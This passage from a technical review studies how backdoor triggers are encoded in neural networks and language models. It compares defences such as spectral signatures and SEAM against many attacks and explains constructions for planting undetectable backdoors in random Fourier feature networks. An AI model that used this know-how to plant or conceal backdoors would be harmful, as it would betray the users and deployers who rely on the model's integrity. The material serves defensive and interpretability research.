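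This evidence comes from the models' outputs, and it supports the reuse of existing features by ruling out alternatives. It doesn't identify the features or show how the network connects the year to the persona. Fine-tuning could also have strengthened or reshaped the model's general representation of years, in which case the detector would be a modified version of an old one. Comparing an open model's activations on prompts about 1984 before and after the same fine-tuning would test this directly.

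An inductive backdoor also needs a trigger that already means something to the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested the opposite kind, a citation of a particular section of a particular internet standard, which made a model label its input "benign". The model was expected to learn a general rule, such as responding to any technical authority followed by a section number, because this would be simpler to store than one exact sequence of eight tokens. In tests with 42 different prefixes, the backdoor responded more narrowly than expected.

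However, even when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, the planted behaviour can appear without it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of nine triggers. With phrases that resemble the opening of a formatted prompt, such as "You are a SQL expert", the behaviour appeared on about 95% of triggered inputs and at most 18% of others. With fragments of medical notes, such as "mmHg, pulse", it appeared on 28% to 29% of inputs *without* the trigger, almost as often as in a model trained to show the behaviour regardless of the input. The reason is unknown, but a model may already use the opening of a prompt to infer what kind of task will follow, and not use fragments of medical notes in this way.

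## What each account predicts for detection and removal

Defences against backdoors also provide evidence about how backdoors work. Each defence relies on some property of the backdoor, such as having its own neurons, and should fail when the backdoor lacks that property. The three cases in the worked example lead to specific predictions. In case A, the trigger raises u, the network's ordinary evidence for the target class. In case B, it activates a new signal v that has its own connection to the output. In case C, it activates a new signal v, which then raises u.

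A defender who has the training data can compare poisoned images with real members of the target class, since both carry the same label.

| | Case A: reused | Case B: new | Case C: new detector, reused readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real member of the class | u = 1 | u = 1, v = 0 | u = 1, v = 0 |
| Poisoned image | u = 1.5 | u = 0, v = 1 | u = 1.5, v = 1 |
| Expected activations of poisoned images | Like a clear example of the class | Unlike any clean image | Unusual in early layers, ordinary in late ones |
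| Expected cost of removal | Recognition of the class | Almost nothing | Almost nothing early, recognition of the class late |
| Missing from a clean network | Nothing | v | v |

Inferring the encoding from a defence's result is harder. If the trigger in case A raised u to 15, the poisoned images would stand out even though the network had no new feature. If v in case B were very small, a defender could easily miss it.

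### Outliers among the activations

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are two early methods for finding poisoned training images. Activation clustering splits the activations of all images with the same label into two groups. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which these activations vary most and removes the images furthest out along it. Both assume that the trigger causes the biggest split among images with one label. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are idle on clean images, on the similar assumption that the backdoor depends on them.

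Suppose a share p of the images labelled "bird" carry the trigger, which moves their activations a distance D along some direction. If ordinary birds have variance s² in that direction, the total variance along it is

s² + p(1 − p)D².

Let the largest variance among clean birds, in any direction, be 1. If the trigger has a direction of its own, with s² = 0, and p is 10%, D has to be above 3.3 for that direction to have the greatest variance. If p is 1%, D has to be above 10. The spectral signatures method can therefore miss a completely new feature that is weak or rare. It can also catch a reused feature, because a trigger that shifts activations by D = 5 along the direction in which clean birds already vary most puts the poisoned images five standard deviations from the average clean bird.

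The original content of a poisoned image also makes detection results harder to interpret. A dirty-label image marked "bird" may still show a dog, and its activations could be unusual because of the dog. Clean-label poisoning removes this difference because the label matches the picture. When Zhang and colleagues tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10, it found every image with the BadNets patch but none with a clean-label patch. Spectral signatures found all of the BadNets images and 54% of the clean-label ones. Both patches were probably new to the network, so the failures are weak evidence that triggers reuse existing features.

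*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups under a wide range of published attacks. It also presented attacks that still worked with much less separation. The second result doesn't show that the less separable backdoors reuse existing features, because a new feature with a smaller effect would also make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones.

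### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families according to what they assume, and give a reason why each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network | Qi and colleagues' attacks |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Hats pasted onto cats |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label attacks |
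| Common features in the clean data are enough for good accuracy | Rare features that the model needs |

The last assumption supports defences that combine many models to guarantee that a limited number of training examples cannot change the final answer. But real datasets contain many useful features that occur in only a few examples, and a defence that ignores these loses accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that, in practice, defences with such guarantees can protect against only a limited number of poisoned examples if they are to stay accurate.

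Only the assumption about separation concerns the inside of the network. A trigger's size is little evidence of how the network encodes it, since Tao and colleagues found small patches that already worked on clean networks, and an attacker can plant a large pattern that no clean network responds to. Clean-label examples can improve clean accuracy because a correctly labelled image of a bird helps the network learn to recognise birds, however it represents the trigger. Most of these failures therefore can't help show whether triggers use new or reused features.

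### Twelve defences and fourteen attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 defences against 14 attacks and found that every defence failed against at least one. They tested 11 on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and the twelfth on only three triggers. All 11 worked against the BadNets patch.

They explain the failures by the two properties they measured during training, orthogonality (the angle between clean and triggered gradients) and linearity. They expect pruning and retraining to work best when the angle is large, and outlier searches to work best when linearity is high. The table shows eight of the CIFAR-10 attacks. NAD repairs a network by retraining it. The last two columns give the share of poisoned training images that each method found.

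| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Success after fine-pruning | Success after NAD | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 79° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojanNN patch | 75° | 1.00 | 2% | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| Lira, invisible noise | 73° | 1.00 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| SIG, fence-like stripes | 72° | 0.77 | 79% | 96% | 80% | 100% |
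| WaNet, slight warping | 65° | 0.82 | 2% | 1% | 80% | 100% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 1% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 91% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The composite trigger fits the reuse account best, because it has by far the smallest angle and every defence in the table failed against it. The BadNets patch fits the new-feature account equally well.

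Between these extremes, the pattern is much weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Lira and SIG have large angles but survived fine-pruning, while WaNet and the Instagram filter have smaller angles and did not. Across the 13 attacks with reported angles, the rank correlation between angle and success rate after fine-pruning is only about −0.17. Linearity has similar exceptions. Spectral signatures missed TrojanNN and Lira, which have linearity scores of 1.00, but found every image with the Instagram filter, which scores 0.82.

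The results also depend on the dataset and network. On traffic signs, the Instagram filter still worked 78% of the time after fine-pruning, whereas Lira fell to 0.3%. Spectral signatures found all the TrojanNN images in the traffic-sign data but also flagged almost 30% of the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the angles only on CIFAR-10, so these reversals don't directly contradict their explanation. But the reversals show that the kind of trigger doesn't determine how hard a backdoor is to remove.

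SEAM, another retraining method, was the most successful repair. It cut the success rates of 11 of the 14 CIFAR-10 attacks to below 4%, while lowering clean accuracy by at most five points. Lira fell to 2% and SIG to 0.1%, so both could be separated from the ordinary task, even though fine-pruning and NAD had failed to remove them. The exceptions were the clean-label patch at 23%, Reflection at 27% and the composite trigger at 52%. Reflection and the composite trigger have the two smallest angles of all the attacks measured.

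Zhang and colleagues' class-specific patches allow a more controlled comparison because they keep the trigger the same and change only what the network has to combine with it.

| Patch works on | Angle | Success after fine-pruning | Success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 79° | 1% | 1% |
| Class 0 only | 50° | 7% | 12% |
| Class 3 only | 49° | 50% | 43% |
| Class 7 only | 47° | 9% | 12% |

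All three class-specific backdoors were harder to remove, as expected if they depend on features that the network needs for its ordinary work. But their angles are almost the same, while their success rates after repair are very different. The overlap between the particular classes may matter more than the average overlap of the gradients. (In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, class 3 is cats, and this backdoor turned them into frogs.)

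### Comparing with clean networks

If poisoning adds a feature, comparing poisoned networks with clean ones should help reveal it. For each of three triggers, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 clean and 30 poisoned networks, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their weights. Its AUROC was 1.00 for a patch, 0.84 for Blended and 0.62 for WaNet, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the low AUROC for WaNet to its low linearity, but linearity cannot explain why Blended was harder to detect than the patch, since their linearity scores are 1.00 and 0.99. The exact AUROC values are also uncertain because there were only 60 networks per trigger.

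A patch trigger evidently leaves a consistent trace in the weights, as expected if the network learns a new detector. However, work on language models by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that such a trace may not be the backdoor itself. Comparing a model with a clean reference can show that it has learned to recognise a string, but the backdoor may depend on other weights.

### What removal costs

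The clearest measurements come from Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments on vision transformers. When they removed a backdoor's direction, the drop in accuracy on the target class ranged from a few percentage points to a complete loss.

Kulumba and colleagues stopped the French trigger in Gaperon by corrupting its last position. Corrupting its other eight tokens from layer 28 onwards had almost no effect. If the backdoor has a new detector and a reused readout, intervening early should damage ordinary French less than intervening late. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this damage at scale, so their experiment does not test the prediction.

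They did find that corrupting the last position, with either random noise or ordinary English words, could make the output nonsensical. They suggest that the trigger's signal and the model's language signal are entangled in their later effects. However, the model also uses this position to predict the next word, so overwriting it would cause damage even if the trigger had a completely separate direction. The vision transformer experiments removed only one direction. A comparable test in Gaperon would remove a trigger direction at each layer and then check how well the model still writes French when the trigger is absent.

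Lasnier and colleagues came closer to such a test when they ablated the shared German heads. The ablation also damaged the model's handling of ordinary German, as expected if the backdoor reuses an existing readout. Nobody has shown that removing the early detector does less damage.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Every defence described so far failed on particular backdoors, and a better defence might succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient algorithm, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Someone trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish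 the classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing.

One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any classifier. It is undetectable to someone who cannot see the weights, but they make no attempt to hide it from someone who can. The added mechanism checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the output if it is. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input that activates the mechanism, even by reading the weights. The proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This backdoor is as separate from the ordinary task as the one in case B, so a defender's failure to find a trigger does not show that a backdoor uses old features.

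Another construction withstands full inspection of the weights and training data, but only for a special kind of network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer and classifies an input by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets the output weights wᵢ. The attacker trains correctly on the correct data and interferes only with the random numbers. They draw the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. A sum of 0.7 becomes about −0.7, and the label flips.

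Every hidden unit in this network contributes to both the backdoor and the network's ordinary function, and the readout weights are all honestly trained. The attacker adds a relationship among the gᵢ that would almost never occur in a wide network with honestly drawn weights. The backdoor is therefore new, but it has no separate component that a defender could search for or prune.

Spectral methods fail here because they compare variances. The gᵢ cluster at regular intervals along the secret direction, but their variance in that direction is close to what it would be without the backdoor. To detect the clustering without knowing the direction, a defender would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem. A similar construction for random one-layer ReLU networks relies on a different problem, finding a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

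### Do the 2026 lattice results matter?

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced continuous learning with errors in *Continuous LWE* (2020). They proved that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) proved that the problem is at least as hard as ordinary learning with errors, on which much of modern cryptography depends. It is therefore also hard if lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers.

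In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than earlier methods as the problems grow. It applies to module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. The best practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure, but the new algorithm exploits it (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

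General lattices do not have this structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind those systems. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) also describes the generic problems as apparently still unbroken.

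The assumption behind the undetectable backdoor therefore seems intact, because it concerns lattices in general and an algorithm for a special family does not solve the general problem. This is an inference, since neither assessment discusses continuous learning with errors. It also depends on CIRG's description of what the algorithm can attack, because the title of Anthropic's paper mentions "integral lattices". The results do not directly affect the ReLU construction, which uses a different assumption.

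### What the proof implies for new and old features

An efficient test that could always distinguish planted features from ordinary ones could also distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, if their assumption holds, no such test exists for random Fourier feature networks. Comparing a suspect network with clean ones doesn't help, because each clean network has its own random weights and the planted weights look like another random draw.

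The proof limits the search for unknown backdoors, but it doesn't prevent researchers from studying how a known one works. In most of the experiments on new and reused features, the researcher already knows the trigger. In this construction, a single triggered input and its original reveal the key, since x′ − x = k.

The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues also does not show that ordinary deep networks can hide backdoors this well. They call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the planted pattern would survive if training changed all of the network's weights, as it normally does. They also think that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, because spectral methods have worked against data poisoning.

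They also prove that any network has a version with one more layer that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent never changes. Two networks can therefore behave identically, backdoor included, even though retraining changes only one of them. So a backdoor may survive retraining because of how the network stores all its functions, whether or not the backdoor shares features with them.

### Why poisoning offers less room to hide

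Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can only poison the training data, and cannot set the weights directly, a defender can efficiently learn any trigger rule the attacker can plant. The proof covers rules that affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples produces a model that follows the rule, a defender with m labelled examples, both triggered and untriggered, can learn the rule by running the same training procedure.

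Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, the backdoor should activate if the number in a secret position is at least 512. Under the other, it should activate if a weighted sum of all the numbers, with secret weights, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the range of scores across the models after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would score 50%.

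| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the models memorised most of the poisoned examples but did not learn a detector that worked on new ones. Poisoning can therefore create a new detector only if training can find it. This limits the attacker to a much narrower range of detectors than in Goldwasser and colleagues' attack, where the attacker plants the pattern through the choice of random numbers and training does not have to discover it.

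In practice, a defender rarely has thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko also used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, labelled them by how the backdoored model behaved, and tested rules that required up to ten phrases to appear together. For rules with one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten phrases, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately even with 10,000 examples.

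The defender's model learns which inputs activate the backdoor, but it may represent them differently from the attacker's model, so recovering this rule does not identify the features the attacker's model uses. Finding out whether that model learned a new feature to detect the trigger would still require looking inside it, and preferably comparing it with a version trained without the poisoned data.
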